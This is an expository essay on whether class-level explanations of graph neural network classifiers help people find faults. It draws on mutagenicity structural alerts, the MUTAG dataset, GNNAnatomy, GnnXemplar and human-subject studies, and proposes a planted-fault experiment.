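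An alert is correct if chemicals that contain it tend to be mutagenic, while a class pattern is correct if the classifier uses it to predict "mutagenic". But a classifier that predicts the mutagenicity of real chemicals well must account for the exceptions to the alerts, so those exceptions suggest what a faithful explanation of the classifier would have to include.

### From DNA damage to a list of substructures

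Many mutagens are electrophiles, molecules that react with electron-rich sites such as those in DNA. According to *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*, most known alerts are for groups that react in this way or a similar one, such as epoxides. Aromatic amines and aromatic nitro compounds are different because the body must first metabolize them into something more reactive. A nitro group therefore indicates that a molecule may become more reactive, and the rest of the molecule can affect whether it does.

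John Ashby and Raymond Tennant compiled one of the best-known early lists. They based it on laboratory tests for mutations and on cancer studies in animals, according to *Automated detection of structural alerts (chemical fragments) in (eco)toxicology*. Later lists have absorbed and extended it, including one by Benigni and Bossa that is built into Toxtree and the OECD QSAR Toolbox, two programs for predicting toxicity.

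Experts can derive an alert from what they know about how a chemical causes harm, or a program can cut molecules into pieces and look for fragments that are more common in toxic molecules. *In silico toxicology* notes that the second method often finds alerts that nobody can link to a mechanism. An expert's alert usually comes with an explanation, which may also suggest how to make the molecule safer. Class patterns from a graph classifier are more like the alerts a program finds, because they come without an explanation of why they should matter.

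Kazius and colleagues combined both methods in 2005 when they assembled the 4,337 molecules that graph researchers now call Mutagenicity. Each molecule had a result from the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria. They derived 29 alerts, which they called toxicophores. Labelling a molecule mutagenic if it contained one of these misclassified 18% of the collection. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the graph network GIN misclassified roughly the same share of held-out molecules from this collection. The comparison slightly favours the toxicophores because Kazius and colleagues derived them from the same molecules, but they reported an error of only 15% on 535 other chemicals.

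The length of such a list depends on how general its patterns are. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* describes a method that extracted 210 "activating" features for mutagenicity from statistical models. The researchers compared these features with 18 of the toxicophores and found at least one match for 16 of them. Of the 210 features, 93 contained a toxicophore. Often, several features were variations on one central group, which a toxicologist would have written as a single alert. For the aromatic azo group, which has two nitrogens joined between two rings, the method found a feature with only one of the rings. This didn't count as a match, although a chemist would see the connection at once.

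The other 117 features contained none of the 18 toxicophores. Some may be unknown causes of mutations, and others may be artifacts of the data. A person checking a classifier would have to tell them apart, which is much more work than confirming that a list includes the nitro group.

### Two predictions and an expert

Drug companies use alerts under ICH M7, an international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines. Making a drug can leave traces of many other chemicals, and testing all of them in a laboratory would be slow and expensive. The guideline lets a company start with two computer predictions, one from a system of expert rules and one from a statistical model. If neither gives a warning, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. If either does, the company can run an Ames test or keep the impurity below a limit, normally 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine that people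 take for many years.

Lhasa Limited (2026) sells a program of each type, Derek Nexus for expert rules and Sarah Nexus for statistics. Each alert in Derek describes a substructure that experts believe causes a particular toxic effect. Lhasa Limited's *Derek Nexus version 6.3 Mutagenicity QMRF* (2023) explains that experts derive the alerts from toxicity data and biological mechanisms, sometimes including how the body metabolises the chemical. Every alert has a comment describing how they derived it, so a user who doubts the alert can read the case for it. A subgraph that a generator has just produced has no such comment.

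An expert can also review the predictions, which matters most when the two disagree or when an alert is known to have many exceptions. For example, only some aromatic amines are mutagens. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* gives reviewers an extra calculation for these amines. A nitrenium ion is a reactive, positively charged ion that the amine can form, and other groups on the ring can affect its stability. Two molecules can therefore contain the same alert but differ in mutagenicity because of an atom several bonds away.

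ICH M7 uses class patterns in a more limited way than some advocates of class-level explanations propose. The approved list is a first filter, a second model works independently of it, and a person can look at the individual molecule before a decision is final.

### How often the alerts are wrong

*Alarms about structural alerts* (Alves, Muratov and colleagues, 2016) describes a growing concern that alerts "disproportionally flag too many" chemicals as toxic. The UNC Eshelman School of Pharmacy, where some of the team worked, notes that the cholesterol drug Lipitor has five structural alerts for toxicity but is not toxic. Alves and colleagues conclude that an alert in a molecule is only a hypothesis about toxicity, whether it came from an expert or from statistics. They recommend combining alerts with statistical models that consider the whole molecule.

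Ferrari and Gini (2010), in *An open source multistep model to predict mutagenicity from statistical analysis*, also argue that an alert alone can't determine the result of an Ames test, because other parts of the molecule can change it. Their model combines alerts with statistics and puts some chemicals in a separate "suspicious" group. The table shows the results they report for the 3,367 chemicals in its training set.

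| Ames result | Predicted mutagenic | Predicted non-mutagenic | Suspicious | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic (1,883) | 1,798 | 69 | 15 | 1 |
| Non-mutagenic (1,484) | 169 | 1,239 | 76 | 0 |

The model correctly identifies 95% of mutagens (its sensitivity) and 83% of non-mutagens (its specificity). The suspicious group contains five times as many non-mutagens as mutagens.

These figures are probably too good. The model gives the correct answer for 90% of the chemicals, but Ferrari and Gini estimate that the Ames test itself is only 85% reproducible. A model that agrees with its training labels more often than repeated tests agree with each other has probably learned some of the errors in those labels.

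The problem of too many warnings gets worse when mutagens are rare. In this training set, 56% of the chemicals are mutagens, and only 9% of the "mutagenic" predictions are wrong. Suppose a company applies the same model to 1,000 impurities, of which 100 are mutagens. If the model's error rates on mutagens and on safe chemicals stay the same, it will correctly flag 95 mutagens but also flag about 102 safe chemicals, so more than half of its warnings will be false.

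The precision of a class pattern also depends on the collection of graphs used to measure it. A pattern that is 92% precise on a balanced benchmark could be much less precise on the chemicals a company screens. Someone who approves patterns for a classifier needs to know which collection the figures come from.

### The nitro group in MUTAG

Graph researchers often treat the nitro group as the correct explanation for the mutagenic class in MUTAG. XGNN's patterns for this class include a carbon ring with a nitro group, and GraphOracle ranks the nitro group first. Lu and colleagues found a six-atom ring with the shapes of NO₂ and NH₂, which they say matches the ground truth in the study the data came from.

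But that study, by Debnath and colleagues (1991), covers only nitro compounds, so all 125 mutagens and all 63 non-mutagens should contain a nitro group. A substructure search of the file would confirm this in less than a second, and any paper that uses the nitro group as the correct explanation should report the result of such a search.

Toxicologists are right to treat nitro groups as a warning sign, because they compare nitro compounds with all other chemicals. Debnath and colleagues asked more narrowly why some nitro compounds are more mutagenic than others. Their paper's title mentions molecular orbital energies, which affect how easily a molecule gains or loses electrons, and hydrophobicity, its tendency to avoid water. Both are properties of the whole molecule, so there may be no small subgraph that correctly explains mutagenicity in MUTAG.

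Finding the nitro group is weak evidence that an explainer has learned anything from the classifier. On MUTAG, a program that ignored the classifier and returned the group most often attached to a ring in the data would probably return the nitro group for the mutagenic class, and a chemist would find that answer convincing. The program would also return the nitro group for the non-mutagenic class. Researchers could use such a program as a baseline for explainers to beat.

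A classifier may still use nitro groups by responding to how many there are. Lu and colleagues show ten molecules from each class and point out that rings with attached nitro or amino groups appear in both, but more often in the mutagens. They warn that someone who saw only the explanation might wrongly conclude that non-mutagens don't have these groups. Suppose, using invented counts, that 60 of the mutagens and 6 of the non-mutagens have at least two nitro groups. For a perfect classifier, the pattern "at least two nitro groups" would then have a precision of 91%, compared with 66% for "a nitro group". But a chemist could not tell from a picture of one ring with one nitro group that the number matters.

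The evidence from Lu and colleagues has its own limits. They added the six-atom ring to their list of shapes as an informed guess, because chemists already associate it with mutagenicity. Their classifier also receives no information about the elements, so the result can show only that the classifier responds to a forked shape near a ring, which could be a carboxyl group as easily as a nitro group.

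Mutagenicity would be a more convincing test of whether an explainer has found the right pattern, because it includes many chemicals without nitro groups and has a published list of 29 toxicophores for comparison. Even if the explainer's patterns matched the list, that would not prove that the classifier uses the toxicophores.

### Different subsets, different patterns

Alerts for mutagenicity cover many unrelated chemical groups, so one pattern is unlikely to explain the whole class. Lu and colleagues argue more generally that graphs in the same class can have different structures, and that a classifier may need different evidence for each subset of the class. They also note that non-mutagens have no consistent structure, so there may be no pattern for that class.

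Their method, GNNAnatomy, lets a user look for such subsets on a scatterplot where each dot is a graph. The horizontal position summarises the classifier's internal vector for the graph, and the vertical position summarises how often each small shape occurs in it. Dots that are close horizontally but far apart vertically are graphs with similar internal vectors but different structures. The user draws a line around some of the dots, and GNNAnatomy returns the shape that best separates the two classes within the selection.

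To choose this shape, GNNAnatomy uses the simple linear model that it has trained to imitate the classifier. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the average frequency of a shape in the selected graphs of each class, and let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the linear model's weights for the shape. The scoring formula simplifies to

$$(f_0-f_1)(w_0-w_1)$$

and the shape with the highest score becomes the explanation.

Lu and colleagues tried this on Reddit-Binary, a set of 2,000 graphs of online threads, each either a discussion or a series of questions and answers. For discussions, GNNAnatomy returned a star with an extra branch. For question-and-answer threads, it returned a shape in which every node on one side connects to every node on the other, as when two experts both answer everyone. The branched star best separated the classes in one subset of threads, but the question-and-answer shape did so in another, where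 the discussions had far fewer branches. Lu and colleagues conclude that the classifier falls back on the question-and-answer shape when the branched star is missing.

The formula suggests a weaker conclusion. Suppose the weight difference $w_0-w_1$ is 2 for the branched star and −2 for the question-and-answer shape, where class 0 is discussions. The frequencies in this table are invented too.

| Subset | Shape | Frequency in discussions | Frequency in question threads | Score |
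|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many branches | Branched star | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Many branches | Question-and-answer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Few branches | Branched star | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Few branches | Question-and-answer | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The explanation changes from one subset to the other only because the frequencies differ, since the weights are the same in both. GNNAnatomy fits a single linear model to all the threads, so it can't show that the classifier itself works differently in the second subset. It does show that a single picture of a discussion would represent the threads with few branches poorly, which supports the argument against one explanation per class.

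Removing the shapes from real threads gave results that are hard to interpret. Even when Lu and colleagues removed 40% or more of a discussion's edges, some branching remained and the prediction hardly changed. Removing the question-and-answer shape changed the prediction much more, but it also created new branches, so the classifier could have been responding to either the missing shape or the new branches.

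### Joining sufficient reasons with "or"

If several patterns are each enough for a class, the natural explanation is a list joined by "or". *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because it contains either NO₂ or NH₂. The paper writes its patterns as class expressions, formulas from a branch of logic that describes categories of things. For example,

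$$\text{Carbon}\sqcap\exists\,\text{to}.(\text{Nitrogen}\sqcap\exists\,\text{to}.\text{Oxygen})$$

describes any carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen that is bonded to an oxygen. The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\exists\,\text{to}$ means "has a link to at least one".

This notation is precise, but it has limits that matter for mutagenicity. In standard logic, adding a second "$\exists\,\text{to}.\text{Oxygen}$" changes nothing because the same oxygen satisfies both, so the expression above can't distinguish a nitro group from a nitrogen with only one oxygen. The method also lacks "or", which the paper leaves to future work, so a user gets several expressions for a class and has to work out how they fit together.

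The paper tests its method on an artificial network in which the classifier labels nodes instead of whole graphs. Fidelity reached 0.97 when the search chose expressions by how often they agreed with the classifier, but only about 0.50 when it chose those that produced the highest output from the classifier. So maximising the output has the same weakness for expressions as for generated graphs.

Joining patterns with "or" would make higher coverage easy to achieve, because each new pattern can only add to the graphs covered. But it can also add graphs that the classifier assigns to another class, and it gives the user one more pattern to check.

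### When exact subgraphs hardly repeat

A list of subgraphs is useful only if the same subgraphs recur often. Molecules suit this approach because they consist of a few elements joined in a limited number of ways. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, argue that the approach fails in large real-world networks, where each node can have hundreds of features. They study node classification, such as assigning a topic to each document in a citation network.

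Their explainer, GnnXemplar, replaces repeated subgraphs with typical nodes, which it calls exemplars. For every node in the training data, it finds the $k$ nodes with the same predicted class whose internal vectors are closest. A node that appears in many of these lists is a good candidate, because many others resemble it. If $R(v)$ is the set of nodes that have $v$ on their list, the program looks for a set $A$ of $b$ exemplars that maximises

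$$\Pi(A)=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{v\in A}R(v)\big|}{|V_{\text{train}}|}$$

where $V_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training nodes.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so GnnXemplar picks one exemplar at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new nodes. Suppose three candidates represent 40, 35 and 20 nodes. The first two share 30 nodes, and the third shares none with either. GnnXemplar picks the first candidate and then the third, because the third adds 20 new nodes and the second adds only five. Armgaan and colleagues prove that this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

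A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar. It receives summaries of some nodes that the exemplar represents and some that it doesn't, and writes a short Python function to tell them apart. GnnXemplar runs the function and sends the misclassified cases back to the language model, which revises the function. When the function is accurate enough or the attempts run out, the language model translates it into English. The explanation of a class joins the rules for all its exemplars with "or". Armgaan and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent account that makes more than ten transactions a week, averages less than $100 per transaction, and differs from most of its neighbours in how often it makes transactions.

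The GnnXemplar paper compares its method with GNNInterpreter, GCNeuron and GLGExplainer. To adapt these three methods to nodes, it treats each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph. The table gives fidelity, measured as agreement with the classifier on test nodes.

| Network | Nodes | GnnXemplar | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 2,708 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
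| WikiCS | 11,701 | 0.78 | no score |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 0.84 | no score |
| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Questions | 48,921 | 0.92 | no score |
| Minesweeper | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes | 300 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The low scores of the earlier methods are weak evidence that exact subgraphs rarely repeat, though Armgaan and colleagues say the scores confirm it. In 14 of the 24 attempts, an earlier method produced no score because it ran out of memory, failed to find a formula or couldn't handle the type of features. The earlier methods also did badly on BA-Shapes, where rare subgraphs can't be the cause, because this artificial network repeats the same house shape by design and its nodes have no features.

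Their claim is still probably true of networks with many features. In Citeseer, each document has 3,703 features, and two documents match only if they agree on all of them. Two neighbourhoods match only if every document in one has a match in the same position in the other. Counting the repeats directly would be more convincing than inferring them from another method's failure.

GnnXemplar's rules also depend partly on the classifier. The summaries given to the language model include the classifier's predicted classes for a node's neighbours. One rule identifies papers on neural networks partly by whether the papers they are linked to are on the same topic. To apply such a rule to a new paper, someone may first have to run the classifier on its neighbours, and the rule doesn't explain how the classifier labelled them.

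### Six alerts or fifty

Derek's alerts show how quickly a list grows when it has to cover more than the most common cases. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* applied Derek's 133 alerts for bacterial mutagenicity to two collections of chemicals, one from the Vitic Intermediates database and one from PubChem. The same six alerts accounted for most of the matches in both collections, and the rest came from another 44 alerts in the first and 45 in the second.

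If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the same guess used earlier for class patterns, a chemist could review the top six in an hour. Reviewing all 50 that matched chemicals in the first collection would take more than eight hours, and the full list of 133 would take about 22. The top six account for most of the matches, but the other 44 may matter more to someone looking for a rare fault.

The six common alerts also tend to be more general, while many of the others are narrowly defined and apply to only a few chemicals. General alerts keep the list short but probably have more exceptions, as aromatic amines do. A reviewer could remove some of these exceptions by splitting the general alerts into more specific ones, but this would lengthen the list.

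More than 80 of Derek's alerts matched nothing in either collection. According to the paper, some of the groups they describe are rare among drug impurities because chemists seldom use them to make drugs. A reviewer checking a classifier used to screen drug impurities could reasonably skip these alerts, but another company might need them if it later used the same classifier to screen pesticides.

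## Do class patterns help people find faults in a classifier?

Ten minutes to review an alert and two minutes to read a single explanation are both guesses. The case for checking class patterns depends on what people can find in the time they have, and only tests with people can show that. There seems to be no published experiment that timed or scored people checking the same graph classifier with class-level explanations and with instance-level ones. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) make the right comparison and report that concepts shared by many graphs give better insight than GNNExplainer's output, but better insight doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more faults.

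Studies with people measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: which explanation people prefer, how well they can predict the classifier's output, and whether they catch its faults. Suppose a classifier wrongly treats chlorine as a sign of safety. A chemist may like an explanation that shows only a nitro group, because it agrees with what she knows. If chlorine decides the prediction for 2% of molecules, she might also predict the output correctly for the other 98% and still miss the fault.

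### What people prefer

Armgaan and colleagues surveyed 60 people with backgrounds in computer science or engineering about the rules that GnnXemplar generates for typical nodes. Each person answered five questions, each showing a class-level explanation both as text and as a drawing of a subgraph. People chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. The vote was closest, at 36 to 24, on a question for which the researchers had deliberately picked a small, simple subgraph. Drawings may therefore work better for molecules than for large networks.

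A drawing can't show 128 feature values for every node, so Armgaan and colleagues left the node features out of the text as well. This made the comparison fairer, but participants judged the rules without the keywords that normally make them easy to read. The researchers also told them there were no right or wrong answers, so the survey can't show whether anyone understood the classifier.

Other surveys asked people with chemical knowledge to choose between instance-level explanations. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), 15 medicinal chemists answered 24 questions such as "Which atoms drive the low solubility of the molecule?" They chose between maps of the important atoms, one of them random, without knowing which method had produced each map. They clearly preferred maps from a network trained with extra constraints.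 But a chemist can answer that question without thinking about the network. Their votes were also more evenly spread for melting point, which is harder to explain, than for solubility.

*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) used a similar design, with 19 questions and nine explanations for each compound. The researchers told participants to judge only how plausible each explanation was, and reported that their own method, SEAL, came closest to human intuition. *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021) relied on one expert to judge plausibility, but also tested how much the explanations changed when the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned, even if it looks plausible.

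Choosing the explanation that chemists prefer could even hide a fault. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compares counterfactual explanations for molecules. Several chemists said they preferred a method called CF² because it removed an entire nitro group from one of the molecules. The other methods found different changes that also altered the prediction, though some made no chemical sense. Someone checking the classifier should want to know if a senseless change can turn "mutagenic" into "non-mutagenic", and the explanation the chemists liked best would not have shown this.

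### Can people predict the classifier?

Researchers can test understanding more directly with a simulatability test, in which they show people an input and an explanation and ask what the model will predict. According to *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022), this is one of the only tests with people that measures how well an explanation works rather than how much people like it.

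Some studies ask people only whether they feel able to predict the model's behavior. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), participants rated explanations of a graph network this way and tended to accept those they rated highly. *GraphXAIN* (2024) had machine-learning researchers and practitioners rate three kinds of explanation on qualities such as how understandable and convincing they were. These ratings can't replace a score, because a false explanation can also be convincing.

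Results from text classifiers are discouraging. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which people saw 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for new texts shown without them. None of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved their predictions.

Class-level explanations have had mixed results with images. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) summarises research at Oregon State University, including XNN, a method that reduces a network's reasoning to a few visual features shared by many images. When non-experts had to tell five kinds of seagull apart, XNN's explanations raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. The explanations made no difference for four kinds of breast cancer cell, because people soon learned to recognise the cells almost as well as the network did. Both tests measured how well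 people classified the images, not how well they predicted the network's output.

The difference matters because people who are good at a task will usually agree with an accurate network even if they don't know how it works. Someone who always gives the correct class will correctly predict the output of a 95% accurate classifier 95% of the time. Her predictions will be wrong only when the classifier makes a mistake, which is when a checker most needs to be right.

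### Trusting the wrong explanation

The Oregon State researchers also found in many of their studies that simple heatmaps, which colour the important parts of one image, raised people's trust in the network without helping them predict its output. Sometimes their predictions got worse. A checker whose predictions got worse would be better off with no explanation, because the heatmap would make her more confident in approving a classifier she understood less.

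Expert knowledge doesn't fully protect against this. Two versions of *GNNAnatomy* explain classifiers trained on MUTAG. Lu and colleagues conclude in one that the main difference between the classes is the number of fused carbon rings, and in the other that it is a carbon ring together with the shapes of nitro and amino groups. They say both explanations agree with known chemistry. The classifiers were different, so both explanations could be right. But a chemist who checked them only against known chemistry would probably have accepted either one for either classifier.

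### The faults people have found

Researchers have used class-level explanations to find real faults, though mostly in classifiers they had trained themselves. Wang and Shen, for example, confirmed that their classifier recognised the House-X shape mainly by counting neighbours.

Armgaan and colleagues found another fault in a classifier that predicts which users in a question-and-answer site's network will stay active. Inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users required at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. Armgaan and colleagues drew some of these neighbourhoods twice, with the true classes and with the predicted ones, and saw that the classifier was labelling the neighbours inactive too, so the rule had correctly described a faulty classifier. Someone who didn't know how inactive users normally connect would have had no reason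 to question the rule. The researchers used this network in two of their five survey questions and could have asked whether anything looked wrong, but they asked only about the format.

*Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* reports a similar finding on an artificial network. The researchers generated a high-scoring graph from their explanation and removed edges that were not part of the planted shape. The classifier's score didn't rise as they expected, and they concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on irrelevant edges.

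These cases show that class-level explanations can reveal faults to people who know the data and the classifier well. They don't show how long finding a fault takes, how many other faults those people missed, or whether instance-level explanations would have worked as well.

GNNAnatomy's interface is meant for this kind of search. It ranks small shapes, plots how the classifier's confidence changes when they are removed, and displays real graphs from each class. Lu and colleagues criticise other visual tools because users have to build their own explanations and may reach inconsistent conclusions. However, they demonstrate GNNAnatomy only with their own case studies, so it is unclear whether two outside users would reach the same conclusions with it.

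Research on images provides a better model for a test. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training images and tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal that a classifier relied on them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also suggested that a classifier used a false cue when it did not.

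### From seagulls to transaction networks

People's tendency to trust an attractive explanation probably carries over from images to graphs, since it doesn't seem to depend on pixels. The size of any benefit is much less likely to carry over. Anyone can see whether a heatmap of a seagull highlights the beak or the wing. A chemist can do something similar with a nitro group, and also knows what such groups do in the body.

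Few people could judge a drawing of three unlabelled nodes from a transaction network. Even a fraud analyst couldn't tell whether the pattern was faulty or just unusual. If labels show that the nodes are accounts paying each other in a loop, she can at least ask whether honest businesses do this too.

The seagull study suggests that explanations help people most with tasks they can't already do, and few people can spot fraud in a network of thousands of accounts. But someone who can't do a task often doesn't know what counts as a good reason for a prediction. People might therefore learn a lot about a transaction network from class patterns without getting better at noticing when the classifier is wrong.

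### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could test this by giving people classifiers with known faults and seeing who finds them in a fixed time. For example, they could attach a harmless fragment to some of the non-mutagenic molecules in a training set, so that the classifier learns to associate the fragment with safety. They would then need to attach the fragment to mutagens and check that the prediction changes, because the classifier might not have learned the fault.

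The faults should also differ in how common they are, with some affecting 10% of molecules, some 1% and some 0.1%. The feature that Sahoo and Mishra planted was so common that it was easy to find.

The researchers would randomly divide chemists into four groups and give everyone an hour with each classifier. One group would get class patterns, another would get instance-level explanations of randomly chosen molecules, and a third would get both. The last group would get only the molecules and the classifier's predictions, because people may find some faults without any explanation.

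A chemist could read 30 instance-level explanations in an hour, at two minutes each. The table gives the chance that at least one of them involves the fault.

| Share of molecules affected | Chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Class patterns have little room to improve on single explanations for the most common fault, unless chemists often fail to recognise it in single explanations. For a fault that affects 1% of molecules, class patterns would do better if more than about a quarter of the chemists who used them found it. But at ten minutes per pattern, chemists could read only six patterns in the hour, so the one showing the fault would have to be among the first six. The researchers should let the explainer choose and rank the patterns, even if it leaves the fault out. They should also record whether the fault was on the list, to separate the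 explainer's failures from the chemists'.

Some of the classifiers should have no planted fault, since otherwise a chemist could get a perfect score by calling every classifier faulty. Suppose one group reports a fault in 80% of the faulty classifiers and 50% of the others, while a second group reports one in 60% and 10%. The second group finds fewer faults but is better at telling the faulty classifiers from the others. To check that a chemist has found the planted fault rather than guessed, the researchers could ask her to name ten molecules that she expects the classifier to get wrong, then run the classifier on them.

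The same chemists could take a prediction test based on *ConSim* (2025), in which people get a global explanation, see examples with the model's predictions, with or without local explanations, and then predict the model's output for new inputs. Half of the new molecules should contain the planted fragment, so chemists can't do well from chemistry alone. Asking the chemists afterward which explanation they preferred would show whether the three outcomes are correlated.

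*ConSim* uses a large language model in place of people, which would make the experiment far cheaper. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends that work, warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A model that already knows many nitro compounds are mutagenic could predict the classifier's outputs quite well without using the class patterns. Language models could help test the experiment's materials, but they can't show what a chemist would notice.

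Finding enough chemists would be hard, given that the survey of medicinal chemists had 15. By the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), researchers would need about 93 checks of faulty classifiers in each group to detect a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70%. If every chemist checked six faulty classifiers, that would take at least 16 chemists per group, or 64 across the four groups, and probably more because checks by the same person aren't independent.

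The Oregon State researchers recommend starting with small studies and working up to large ones, as in drug trials, and publishing the failures. They say computer science discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail. That may be one reason nobody seems to have run this experiment.
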